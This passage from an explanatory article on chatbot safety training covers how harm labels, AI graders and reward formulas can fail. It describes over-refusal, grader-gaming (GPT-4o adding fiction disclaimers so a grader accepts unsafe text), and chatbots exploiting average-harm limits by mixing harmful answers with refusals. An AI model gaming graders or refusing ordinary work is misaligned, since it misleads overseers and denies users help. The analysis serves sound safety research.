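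Passing the test means less when the human raters barely agree. The 10% allowance is a share of their existing disagreement, which is 0.80 for DICES. With a large enough sample, a grader could therefore lower alpha from 0.20 to nearly 0.12 and still pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2, because a grader that answers at random can start to pass when the human alpha is below 0.1. They also note that the test can't detect a mistake the grader shares with the raters.

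Graders also disagree with each other. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies. Those models (two versions of GPT-4o and three small Qwen models) are now dated. On harmful posts about American elections, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) finds that AI graders agree with each other more than people do, and that a majority vote across different families of models does better than any single model. The study treats the higher agreement as a sign of reliability. This is reasonable if the models make independent mistakes, but models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, and their agreement then makes those mistakes harder to notice.

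One likely shared mistake is reacting to alarming words. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Safe RLHF, an earlier training method that uses a cost model to score how harmful each reply is. One user asked how a character in a novel could realistically pick a lock. The reply said this isn't possible without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model gave it 0.80, which counts as unsafe. Another user wanted sensitive information from government databases. The reply refused and called social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets) dangerous and unethical. That reply scored 0.70, also unsafe. The researchers blame both scores on words such as "lock picking", "dangerous" and "unethical". Training against this cost model would penalize a chatbot for explaining why it refuses.

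Pandit and colleagues also trained a scorer on replies that people had labeled simply as harmful or harmless. It scored those two replies 0.05 and 0.35, and it matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The researchers chose the examples and built the test collection themselves, so the comparison may make their method look better than it is.

Indirect evidence also suggests that graders depend on a reply's topic more than they should. Oesterling and colleagues built simple models whose only input was which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appeared in a text. These models predicted the verdicts of the five AI graders with 71% to 83% accuracy. Dangerous topics and dangerous replies tend to go together, so some reliance on topic is legitimate. But if a grader's verdicts depended closely on what a reply enables someone to do, they would presumably be harder to predict from a list of topics.

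According to Shan and Shao, the wording and layout of a rubric and the required answer format can also change the grader's scores. This is a reason to try several versions of the instructions before trusting any of them. In tests by Omar's team, a majority vote over three prompts raised the pass rate from 35% to 41%.

Developers can catch many of these errors with matched pairs. They add alarming words to a harmless reply, or polite words to a harmful one, and check whether the grade changes. Disclaimers are especially worth testing. When Oesterling's team asked GPT-4o to edit unsafe text so that a grader would accept it, GPT-4o sometimes only added a note saying the text was fictional.

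Developers can also collect human labels where the grader is weakest. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tests this idea on synthetic data with a majority and a minority group of people. Collecting more human labels where the AI made more mistakes gave more precise estimates for the minority group than spreading the labels evenly, especially when the minority was small and there was little money for human labels. For the majority group, spreading the labels evenly was slightly better.

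### Serious harm is rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the harm it detects is rare. Suppose one reply in a thousand is seriously harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of the harmful replies (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity). Out of a million replies, 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier flags 950 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless replies, which is 49,950. So only 950 of the 50,900 flagged replies, or about 2%, are actually harmful.

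In general, if a share $p$ of replies is harmful, the chance that a flagged reply really is harmful is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

For the same classifier and a million replies, this gives:

| Share of replies that are harmful | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
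| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The first row is typical of a test collection, and the last two are closer to real use. A developer might test a grader on a collection that is half harmful and find that 95% of its alarms are right. If the developer then runs the grader on ordinary traffic, most of the alarms used to train the chatbot will be false.

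Rates this low are realistic. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. For possible psychosis or mania, it estimated 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. These small percentages represent many people because ChatGPT has so many users. But they measure how often users seem to be in trouble, and harmful replies must be rarer. If one in ten replies to suicidal messages were bad, those bad replies would make up about 0.005% of all replies.

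OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures considerably. A developer who knows a classifier's error rates can estimate the true rate of harm by subtracting the false alarms, but a small mistake in those error rates can distort the estimate. In the example with a 0.1% rate of harm, the classifier flags 5.09% of replies, and the correction recovers the 0.1%. If the specificity is really 94.9% but the developer believes it is 95%, the estimate is 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, the developer would need more than 180,000 replies known to be harmless.

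A low rate of harm can also go undetected in a random sample. If 0.1% of replies were seriously harmful, a reviewer who read 3,000 random replies would have about a 5% chance ($0.999^{3000}$) of finding none. Finding none therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with a clean sample is 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering that limit to 0.01% requires reading 30,000 replies with no serious harm among them.

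The standard remedy is to check in stages. A cheap classifier narrows the search, and people review the replies it flags. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, about 27% of the replies that both flagged would be harmful. With a third such check, 87% of the replies flagged by all three would be harmful. But two graders that are both triggered by the word "unethical" will flag the same harmless refusals, so the second adds little.

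Checking in stages does not catch the harmful replies that the first classifier misses. The example has 50 of these among 949,050 harmless ones, so a person reading unflagged replies at random would find one in about 19,000. A more practical method is to plant replies known to be harmful and count how many the classifier catches. This measures sensitivity only for the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant.

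### Harm appears later, or would have happened anyway

The harm from a reply may come weeks later, build up over many conversations that each look fine, or fall on someone who never used the chatbot. Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop to show how misleading immediate judgments can be. They call their remedy reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

In the shop version, a simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one. A language model then simulates the outcome, for example whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The rater compares two interactions, knowing how each turned out, and the developers train the chatbot on these preferences in the usual way. The method could use human raters, but for training the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to play the customer, simulate the outcomes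 and act as the rater. They collected 10,000 training comparisons each for the shop, restaurant recommendations and course advice.

This method is supposed to help because a rater who judges immediately has to predict the outcome, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. A chatbot that says a television has 8K resolution gets a higher rating whether or not the claim is true. If the outcome comes from a source the chatbot's reply can't affect, a false claim doesn't raise the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer.

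To see whether customers were better off, the researchers scored each decision. A product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. Training on immediate judgments raised satisfaction but lowered the average score to below zero, so the average simulated customer would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight judgments raised both satisfaction and the score.

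Similarly, in the study with real participants, people's first ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot were correlated with how well they had actually done, while first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate judgments had no detectable relationship to it. The benefit may also extend beyond shopping. On a benchmark of how well models avoid making things up, hindsight training raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while the average after training on immediate judgments was 0.43.

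It is less clear how well RLHS would work for serious harm. The chatbots were small, and people took part only in evaluating them. More importantly, the researchers had a table of product features that determined every outcome. For most other advice, the simulator would have to rely on what it had learned in training. If it has learned something false about a drug, it will produce the same wrong outcome every time. The chatbot can't exploit that mistake by lying, but training on those outcomes can teach it the same false information.

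Luck can also make a label misleading. Someone who follows advice to throw away their alprazolam may be fine, and a rater who saw only that outcome would approve of the advice. Simulating many outcomes for each reply and averaging them would help, as long as the simulator reasonably estimates the risk of a seizure after suddenly stopping the drug.

Even a perfect record of what happened wouldn't settle whether the reply caused it. The harm a reply does is the difference between two probabilities:

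$$P(\text{harm after this reply}) - P(\text{harm after the alternative})$$

Measuring the harm a reply caused means comparing what happened with what would have happened under an alternative, such as a refusal, a different reply or a web search. For any one user, only one of these happens. Suppose 1,000 users are about to stop taking diazepam, and 30 of them have a seizure after a careful reply. Without it, 50 would have. (These numbers are invented.) The reply prevented 20 seizures, but a developer who labeled replies by their outcomes would mark it as harmful 30 times. It would look far more dangerous than a chatbot's answer about the weather because the people who received it were already at risk.

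A developer can estimate how much a new version of a chatbot changes the rate of harm by randomly assigning users to the old or new version and comparing what happens to them. This gives an average effect for each version, but no labels for individual replies. When harm is rare, the experiment needs many users. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.1% to 0.05% at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 47,000 users, and the developer has to find out what happened to all of them. It would also be unethical to give users advice known to be dangerous for the sake of comparison.

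For most replies, raters have to judge the difference themselves. The revised medication rule requires them to consider what the user has said they will do otherwise. When developers learn about real outcomes, they can use them to check many such judgments at once. If replies graded 0 appear in incident reports as often as replies graded 3, and the users were in similar situations, the grades probably aren't measuring harm.

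### Auditing a set of labels

A developer can check for most of these errors with a fairly short audit:

1. Decide in advance which error rates would be bad enough to fix or discard the labels. It is tempting to be lenient after seeing the results.
2. Draw a random sample of real replies, and a separate sample of replies labeled harmful. The random sample gives an estimate of how common harm is, with an upper limit if it contains none. The other sample provides enough alarms to study.
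3. Have at least three trained raters judge each reply without seeing the existing label. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough to decide whether an AI grader can replace a rater, though yes/no labels need more. Estimating the rate of a rare harm takes thousands.
4. Read the disagreements and sort them by cause. Retrain raters who misunderstood the task, rewrite ambiguous rules, and keep the vote counts where people's values differ.
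5. Test the labelers, human or AI, on planted replies: known harmful ones, harmless ones full of alarming words, and harmful ones with a polite tone or a disclaimer. These mainly catch honest errors, because someone who labels falsely on purpose may recognize the planted items and answer them correctly.
6. Report missed harm and false alarms separately for each category of harm, and check agreement within each group of raters. Then recalculate the share of alarms that are right, using the rate of harm in real traffic.
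7. Where users have agreed to it, follow up some conversations after a few weeks, including ones whose replies were labeled harmless.
8. Repeat the audit whenever the specification, the grader or the chatbot changes. A chatbot in training keeps producing new kinds of replies, and a grader that was accurate on the old ones may not be accurate on those.

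## Turning the labels into a training penalty

Even accurate labels have to be converted into a single score for each reply before they can be used to train a chatbot. A developer usually starts with at least two scores, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The rule for combining them determines how much extra helpfulness can offset a given amount of harm, and rules that look alike can rank the same two replies in opposite orders.

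Take the person who wants help tracking down a former partner. Suppose the chatbot drafts three replies, and an AI grader scores each one from 0 to 1:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: a complete search plan | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B: how a court can deliver papers without revealing the partner's address | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C: "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Most developers would presumably want B, with C as the second choice and A last.

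### Adding the scores

The obvious approach is a weighted sum of helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$:

$$R = w_h h + w_s s$$

If both weights are 1, A scores 1.2 and B and C each score 1.1, so training favours A, the search plan. Raising the safety weight enough to stop A from winning makes C win, not B. If the weights add up to 1, A wins when the safety weight is below about 0.53, and C wins when it is higher. B never wins, because it would need a safety weight above 0.54 to beat A and below 0.5 to beat C.

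This happens because, in a weighted sum, a point of safety is always worth the same amount of helpfulness. At every possible weight, one of two extreme replies can then beat a compromise. B only just loses, and with a helpfulness of 0.35 it would win in a narrow range of weights. But a developer who tunes the weights by hand could easily go from a chatbot that helps stalkers to one that refuses everybody, and conclude that there is no option in between.

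OpenAI tried fitting the weights to examples. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that human labels had failed in unexpected ways. When messages were about self-harm, some raters favoured replies that gave a US hotline number, which is useless to people in other countries. The team's first chatbot trained on human safety labels refused every harmless request in the test set, because the labels included too few examples of bad refusals.

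The researchers therefore split their policy into yes/no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and each $\phi_i$ is one of these probabilities or a combination of several. To find the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated four replies to each training prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, and penalized any weights that failed to put a better reply at least one point above a worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. The rules then have to favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points. Each type of response had only about 20 weights, so the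 fitting took a few minutes on a laptop. People had to label just 518 replies, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

Members of the team then judged replies from three chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written them:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
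| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave up a little safety but avoided most unnecessary refusals. The safety figures are less certain than they look, because only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal. The method also needs a capable grader. The smallest model tested judged 44% of the yes/no statements correctly, while the largest, similar in size to GPT-4, judged 94% correctly.

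Fitting the weights doesn't remove the basic weakness of adding the scores together. A probability can't exceed 1, so the rules can only subtract a limited amount from a harmful reply's score, but the helpfulness score has no upper limit. If training produces a harmful reply with a much higher helpfulness score than anything in the fitting examples, that reply may still score higher overall than a harmless one.

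### Limiting the average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on harm and maximizes helpfulness within it. Raters checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the replies to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the questions made raters agree more often, on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

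The helpfulness rankings went into an ordinary reward model and the harmlessness rankings into the cost model. Rankings alone would set no fixed cutoff, so the researchers also used the safe/unsafe labels. If $C_1$ is the cost of the more harmful reply in a pair and $C_2$ is the cost of the other, training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma(C_1 - C_2) - \log\sigma(\ell_1 C_1) - \log\sigma(\ell_2 C_2)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and each label $\ell$ is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry formula again, and it pushes the two costs apart. The other terms push harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it. A cost of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

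Ideally, the chatbot would never write a reply with a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

$$\text{maximize } E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] + d \le 0$$

Here $E$ means the average over prompts and replies, and $d$ is a safety margin that the developer chooses. To enforce the limit, the training maximizes $E[R] - \lambda(E[C] + d)$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm is penalized. The chatbot therefore learns from a weighted sum of $R$ and $C$, but the weight adjusts to its behaviour. The multiplier rises when $E[C]$ is above the limit. It falls when $E[C]$ is below the limit, and the training then concentrates on helpfulness.

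Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and repeated the whole procedure three times, adding new prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Human raters found that the share of harmful replies on the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.45%, and that the replies also became more helpful. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still produced smaller improvements than the adjustable weight. This is decent evidence for adjusting the weight during training, although GPT-4 judged the comparison, and the test covered only single exchanges with a model that is now very dated.

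The serious problem is that the limit applies to the average cost, so many harmless replies can offset a very harmful one. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies. 999 are harmless and have a cost of −1, while one helps somebody plan a murder and has a cost of +100. The average is about −0.9, which is within a limit of zero, even with a safety margin of 0.5. A developer who adds easy cooking questions to the training prompts unintentionally makes the limit easier to meet.

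Setting a minimum for the average safety score can distort what the chatbot learns, as the three replies to the would-be stalker show. If the average must be at least 0.5, the chatbot is most helpful when it sends A five times out of eight and C the other three. Its average safety is then exactly 0.5, and its average helpfulness is 0.66, more than twice what it would get by always sending B. In practice, a chatbot would probably vary its replies across prompts, giving full answers where harmful replies add the most helpfulness and refusing elsewhere.

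Later work has tried to make the limit stricter. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors. HC-RLHF replaces the average limit with a safety guarantee at a stated level of confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make it harder for a low average to mask a few extreme replies. The paper's own method leaves the trained chatbot unchanged and balances reward against cost while the chatbot is writing.

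### A fixed penalty

In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues argued that Safe RLHF has problems in both its cost model and its adjustable penalty weight. They object that the cost model is sensitive to trigger words, and that the rankings it learns from can overwhelm the safe/unsafe labels. Five replies to a prompt produce five labels but ten pairs to rank, and ten replies produce 45 pairs. Even when two replies are both harmless, ranking them raises the cost of one. The researchers construct a five-reply example in which this gives a harmless reply a positive cost.

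The results of Dai's team are consistent with this. Their cost model agreed with the safe/unsafe labels on 96% of test replies in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. But the later rounds had harder prompts, which may explain the drop.

Pandit's own comparison is more dramatic but harder to interpret. The Safe RLHF cost model classed only 94 of 1,000 replies from the Safe RLHF chatbot as safe. Pandit's scorer, which used no rankings, classed 786 as safe, and human experts agreed about 714 of them. The cost model's result is strange, because the chatbot's training was supposed to keep this kind of cost score low. Either the cost model works poorly on unfamiliar prompts, or the two teams used it differently.

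Dai and colleagues also tried training against a safety classifier, but this reduced harm much less than training against their combined cost model. The quality of the labels may matter more than whether the scorer also learns from rankings. Pandit's 2,500 training examples deliberately included harmless replies containing sensitive terms, which would teach either kind of scorer not to treat those terms alone as evidence of harm.

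The adjustable price causes a different problem. Because $\lambda$ reacts to the chatbot's behaviour after the fact, training can become unstable. The theory also guarantees the limit only on average across the versions of the chatbot that training passes through, and a developer releases just one of them. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed price that applies only when the average cost is above the limit:

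$$\text{maximize } E[R] - \lambda \max(E[C] - d,\ 0)$$

In this formula, $d$ is the highest acceptable average cost. Suppose the reward is always between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the developer is willing to exceed the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. A penalty weight of at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ is enough, because exceeding the limit by more than $\varepsilon$ would then add a penalty greater than $R_{\max}$, which no gain in helpfulness could offset. With a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, a weight of 100 is enough.

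This argument is about the best possible solution, which real training may not find. The researchers also trained their chatbot with a moderate penalty chosen by experiment, without calculating $R_{\max}$, so the guarantee doesn't cover the chatbot they tested. The limit still applies only to the average, which they acknowledge, saying that enforcing a limit on every reply would make training brittle.

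A developer could partly fix this by replacing every negative cost with zero before taking the average. The 999 harmless replies would then no longer offset the murder plan, which would bring the average to 0.1 and put the chatbot over a limit of zero. But a developer with a looser limit could still miss a single severe case.

Human judges compared the new chatbot's replies with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. They found the new chatbot's reply less harmful 677 times and more harmful 455 times. They found it more helpful 602 times and less helpful 503 times. The researchers replaced both the cost model and the penalty, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the fixed penalty.

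### Multiplying the scores

For safe-completions, the approach OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues multiply the two scores:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Both scores are between 0 and 1. A reply that fully complies with the policy gets $s = 1$, a severe or definite violation gets $s = 0$, and a borderline or minor violation falls in between. A score of $s = 0$ makes the whole reward zero, however helpful the reply is. If the scores were added instead, the reply would keep all of its points for helpfulness.

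For the stalking request, the product is 0.20 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.10 for C. B now scores highest, but the search plan (A) still beats the refusal (C). When the scores are multiplied, doubling the helpfulness makes up for halving the safety, so a perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness below 0.2 loses to A. The product protects against A only if the grader gives it zero for safety. If the grader gives a dangerous reply 0.2 instead, training can still reward the chatbot for writing it.

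OpenAI's definition of helpfulness reduces this problem. The score $h$ is high if the reply does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting a safe alternative. If C explained the refusal and told the user how to contact a family mediator, its helpfulness and reward might both rise to 0.5, more than twice the reward of A or B. A flat refusal gets almost no reward, so training pushes the chatbot toward more helpful refusals.

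In the controlled comparison with a refusal-trained model, AI graders rated the new model's safe replies to malicious prompts more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest grade and a reply with safety information at least the next one. The outside reviewers, whose judgments are more informative, rated a third fewer of the new model's replies clearly unsafe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons and similar risks, the AI graders rated the two models about equally safe and the new one about half a point more helpful.

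GPT-5 improved more over o3, with safety scores 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but those models differ in many other ways. Even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the product. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion model also learned from examples that answered fully, gave only general information, or refused and suggested an alternative, while the refusal-trained model had learned only to comply or refuse. The study included no model trained with a sum in place of the product, so the results support the whole approach more than this formula.

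### Floors and separate rewards

A safety floor also keeps a high helpfulness score from making up for harm. A reply whose safety score is below the floor gets no reward, and any other reply gets its helpfulness score. With a floor of 0.5, A gets 0, B gets 0.3 and C gets 0.1, which is the order most developers would want. This assumes that the floor is in the right place and that the grader is accurate near it, since lowering a reply's safety score from 0.51 to 0.49 removes its entire reward. Replies also earn nothing extra for being safer than the floor requires.

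Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, avoid combining the scores at all. They use a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for harmless ones. For harmful prompts, an automatic moderation service scores the reply in several categories, and the reward depends on the worst score, $m$:

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

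Using the score from the worst category keeps a low score for hate speech from offsetting a high score for violence. The tolerance of 0.1 gives the chatbot some freedom to try different replies.

A safety reward alone would be easy to satisfy with unhelpful replies. If someone asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, a refusal, a blank page and an irrelevant remark about cocktails are all safe. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the replies became very short and the chatbot started refusing harmless requests as well. Adding harmless prompts with their own reward gave a better balance. But this method depends on sorting the prompts correctly in advance, which is difficult for dual-use questions. If the developer labels the request to find a former partner "harmless", the search plan gets the highest reward of the three replies to that request.

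One formula can also combine several of these ideas. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained a chatbot that can look up safety rules when it needs them. A safe reply to a harmful prompt earned 1.5 points and an unsafe one earned 0. For a harmless prompt that merely sounded alarming, a safe answer also earned 1.5, but a refusal earned 0.5. Each faulty lookup subtracted 0.4 points. If the chatbot faked a lookup, the formula multiplied the whole score by zero.

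The average safety score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 68.9% to 99.0% over five tests, while its refusals of harmless prompts fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.3%. A version trained only to imitate good examples was nearly as safe but refused 15.0% of harmless prompts. These results may be somewhat inflated because Qwen3Guard, an automatic safety judge, supplied the scores in both training and the tests. The chatbot may have learned to produce responses that Qwen3Guard scores highly, as well as to behave more safely.

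### Pushing down marked replies

All of these rules need a score for every reply, but sometimes a developer only has replies that people have marked as bad and wants the chatbot to stop writing similar ones.

The unlikelihood loss does this one word at a time. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If the chatbot gives probability $p$ to the next word of a marked reply, the penalty is

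$$-\log(1 - p)$$

At a probability of 0.9 the penalty is 2.3, and at 0.01 it is 0.01. The loss therefore pushes the chatbot hardest away from the words it was most likely to write. But it penalizes every word of a bad reply. Most of the words in "Her sister's profile will show where she lives" are harmless, and lowering their probability doesn't make the chatbot safer. The loss also doesn't specify what the chatbot should write instead, so the probability it removes can shift to nonsensical words.

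Researchers at Meta proposed the Cringe loss in 2022 to deal with the missing alternative. For each word in a marked reply, the method picks another word from the few that the chatbot considers most likely at that point. It then applies the same formula that reward models use for pairs:

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_{\text{alt}}}}{e^{z_{\text{alt}}} + e^{z_{\text{bad}}}}$$

where $z$ is the chatbot's raw score for a word before it converts the scores to probabilities. Since the alternative is already a likely word, the sentence should stay fluent. The assumption is that the alternative is better, and it may not be. Replacing "sister's" with "mother's" leaves the plan just as dangerous. The usual remedy is to have the chatbot write new replies, let a classifier mark the bad ones and repeat the training.

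KTO looks at the whole reply and can learn from good marks too. It starts from $r$, the logarithm of how many times more likely the chatbot has become to write this reply compared with a frozen copy. It also keeps a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the chatbot has drifted from the copy overall. The value of an example is

$$v = \begin{cases} \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{for a reply marked good} \\ \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{for a reply marked bad} \end{cases}$$

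and training raises this value. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off. Developers can give bad marks more weight than good ones, which is useful when complaints are rare. But the method has no notion of severity. If a developer marks everything below a safety score of 0.5 as bad, the search plan goes down, and the court procedure and the refusal go up equally.

KTO also responds less to surprising labels than a reward model trained on pairs does. With the pair formula, a label that contradicts a gap of 3 has a force of 0.95, close to the maximum. In KTO, the force is proportional to $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$, which is 0.25 when $r$ equals $z_0$ and about 0.05 when $\beta(r - z_0)$ is 3 or −3. So if the chatbot has already learned to favour a reply strongly, one bad mark hardly moves it. This helps if the mark is false, but it also weakens an honest report of a rare failure.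 It gives no protection at the start of training, when the chatbot and the copy are identical and every label has full force.

Methods that learn directly from a fixed set of judgments can also damage a model. Loye and colleagues, who trained tool-using agents on small checks, tested one such method, DPO, for comparison. For each task, they sampled 12 replies from Qwen3-8B and paired the best with the worst. After training on these pairs, Qwen3-8B's average risk score fell from 52.7% to 37.6%, but its score on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 60.7%. Two other models collapsed into repeating text or failing to use their tools. These two had the lowest risk scores in the study, presumably because an agent that doesn't act can do little harm. Both had learned from another model's replies, which may have contributed to the collapse.

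### Rubric rewards

In rule-based rewards, OpenAI used the same statements for every prompt that called for the same kind of response. Since 2025, many researchers have written a separate rubric for each prompt. Shan and Shao give the general form as

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the score that reply $y$ to prompt $x$ gets on criterion $c_k$. This is a weighted sum, with more and smaller terms. The terms are easier to check than a single safety score, because a developer can see which criterion a reply failed. Some methods combine the criteria differently, for example by multiplying the scores of successive steps or by training a model to combine them.

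Loye's team scores agents with rubrics that group weighted checks under headings. The score for each heading is twice the weighted share of checks the agent passed, minus one. An agent gets 1 if it passes every check, 0.5 if it passes three of four equally weighted checks, and −1 if it fails them all. The final reward is a weighted average of the heading scores, with extra penalties for unfinished attempts and for skipping the reasoning step, which would be one way to game the rubric.

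Some checks are non-negotiable, and a reply that fails one gets a penalty score for the whole heading. That score is still combined with the scores for the other headings, so a reply that fails can still rank first overall. Suppose the three replies to the stalking request are scored under a safety heading and a helpfulness heading of equal weight, and A fails a non-negotiable safety check that reduces its safety score to −1. A then gets 0 overall, and B and C each get 0.1. If the developer doubles the weight on helpfulness, A gets 0.33 and the other two fall below zero.

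Loye and colleagues tested what each heading contributed by removing them one at a time and retraining Qwen3-8B. Its safety score fell from 84.1% to 72.1% without the checks on what the agent told the user, and to 78.4% without the checks on which tools it used. Removing the checks on what it passed to those tools raised the safety score to 90.3% but lowered its score for ordinary tool use by 3.8 points, a loss that a developer measuring only safety would have missed.

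The exact weights mattered less, since letting GPT-5.1 choose them for each task gave results within three points of those from fixed weights. The rubric also seems to have made training more reliable. With a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, it reduced the average risk score from 37.1% to 28.2%. Two coarser rewards, one based on refusals and safe tools and the other on a single verdict from a safety model, left GLM-4.7-Flash unable to do ordinary tasks. However, the tasks and rubrics were synthetic, and rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter than those GPT-5.1 wrote.

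### Choosing a combination

Ranking the best reply first isn't quite enough, because training also affects the others. A common method, which both Loye's and Wang's teams built on, samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Replies above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If the chatbot happens to write A, B and C once each, the rules have these effects:

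| Rule | A | B | C | Becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 | A |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10 | A and B |
| Helpfulness, or 0 below a safety floor of 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B |
| Product, or 0 below the same floor | 0 | 0.24 | 0.10 | B |
| Rubric with a non-negotiable safety check | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | B and C |

The product gives the right response the highest score, but training on it also makes the search plan more likely, since the plan's score of 0.20 is above the group's average of 0.18. If the chatbot never writes B, training on the product makes A more likely and the refusal less likely.

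A sum is easy to understand and adjust, and it suits qualities that can compensate for one another, such as warmth and brevity. It is a poor choice for serious harm unless the developer checks that no plausible gain in helpfulness can outweigh the penalty.

A limit on average harm lets a developer decide how much harm to tolerate without guessing a penalty weight. That makes sense for mild, frequent problems such as rudeness, where the total is what matters. A fixed penalty weight is simpler to use than an adjustable one, but neither is appropriate for harms so severe that a single case is too many.

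The product works best for dual-use questions, where a careful partial answer is often better than either full compliance or refusal. It requires a grader that will give zeros and a helpfulness score that credits good refusals. Combining the product with a floor removes the reward for A and still rewards replies for being safer than the minimum. For weapons instructions or dangerous medical advice, this combination seems the best option here, if the developer carefully tests the grader around the cutoff.

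Losses that make marked replies less likely are useful when a developer has a list of known failures but no reliable way to score new replies. They take little work, but the developer should keep testing the chatbot's ordinary abilities during training. Rubrics take more work to write, and when a program can't check whether a reply meets them, the reward is only as accurate as the AI grader's decisions.

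## Checking what the penalty taught the model

After a training run, a developer may measure far fewer harmful replies even if the chatbot hasn't learned to avoid harm. The chatbot might instead be refusing anything that sounds risky, or using phrases that happen to satisfy the grader. It might also have become worse on subjects that nobody tested.

### Over-refusal

A penalty on harm favours refusing unless the chatbot is also rewarded for useful answers. Even with that reward, the chatbot has to learn which requests to refuse, and alarming words are an easy cue. A chatbot that relies on them may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process on a laptop.

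Meta's researchers ran into the problem in 2023 with BlenderBot 3x, a successor to BlenderBot 3 that learned partly from user ratings. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, started with a small version of the chatbot that had already been through training on good and bad replies. They used a safety classifier to find unsafe replies in its public conversations, then tried several ways of training on them:

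| Added safety training | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Make the unsafe replies less likely | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| Replace them with one stock message | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| Replace them with varied messages | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Varied messages, made less likely in safe conversations | 99.6% | 90.4% |

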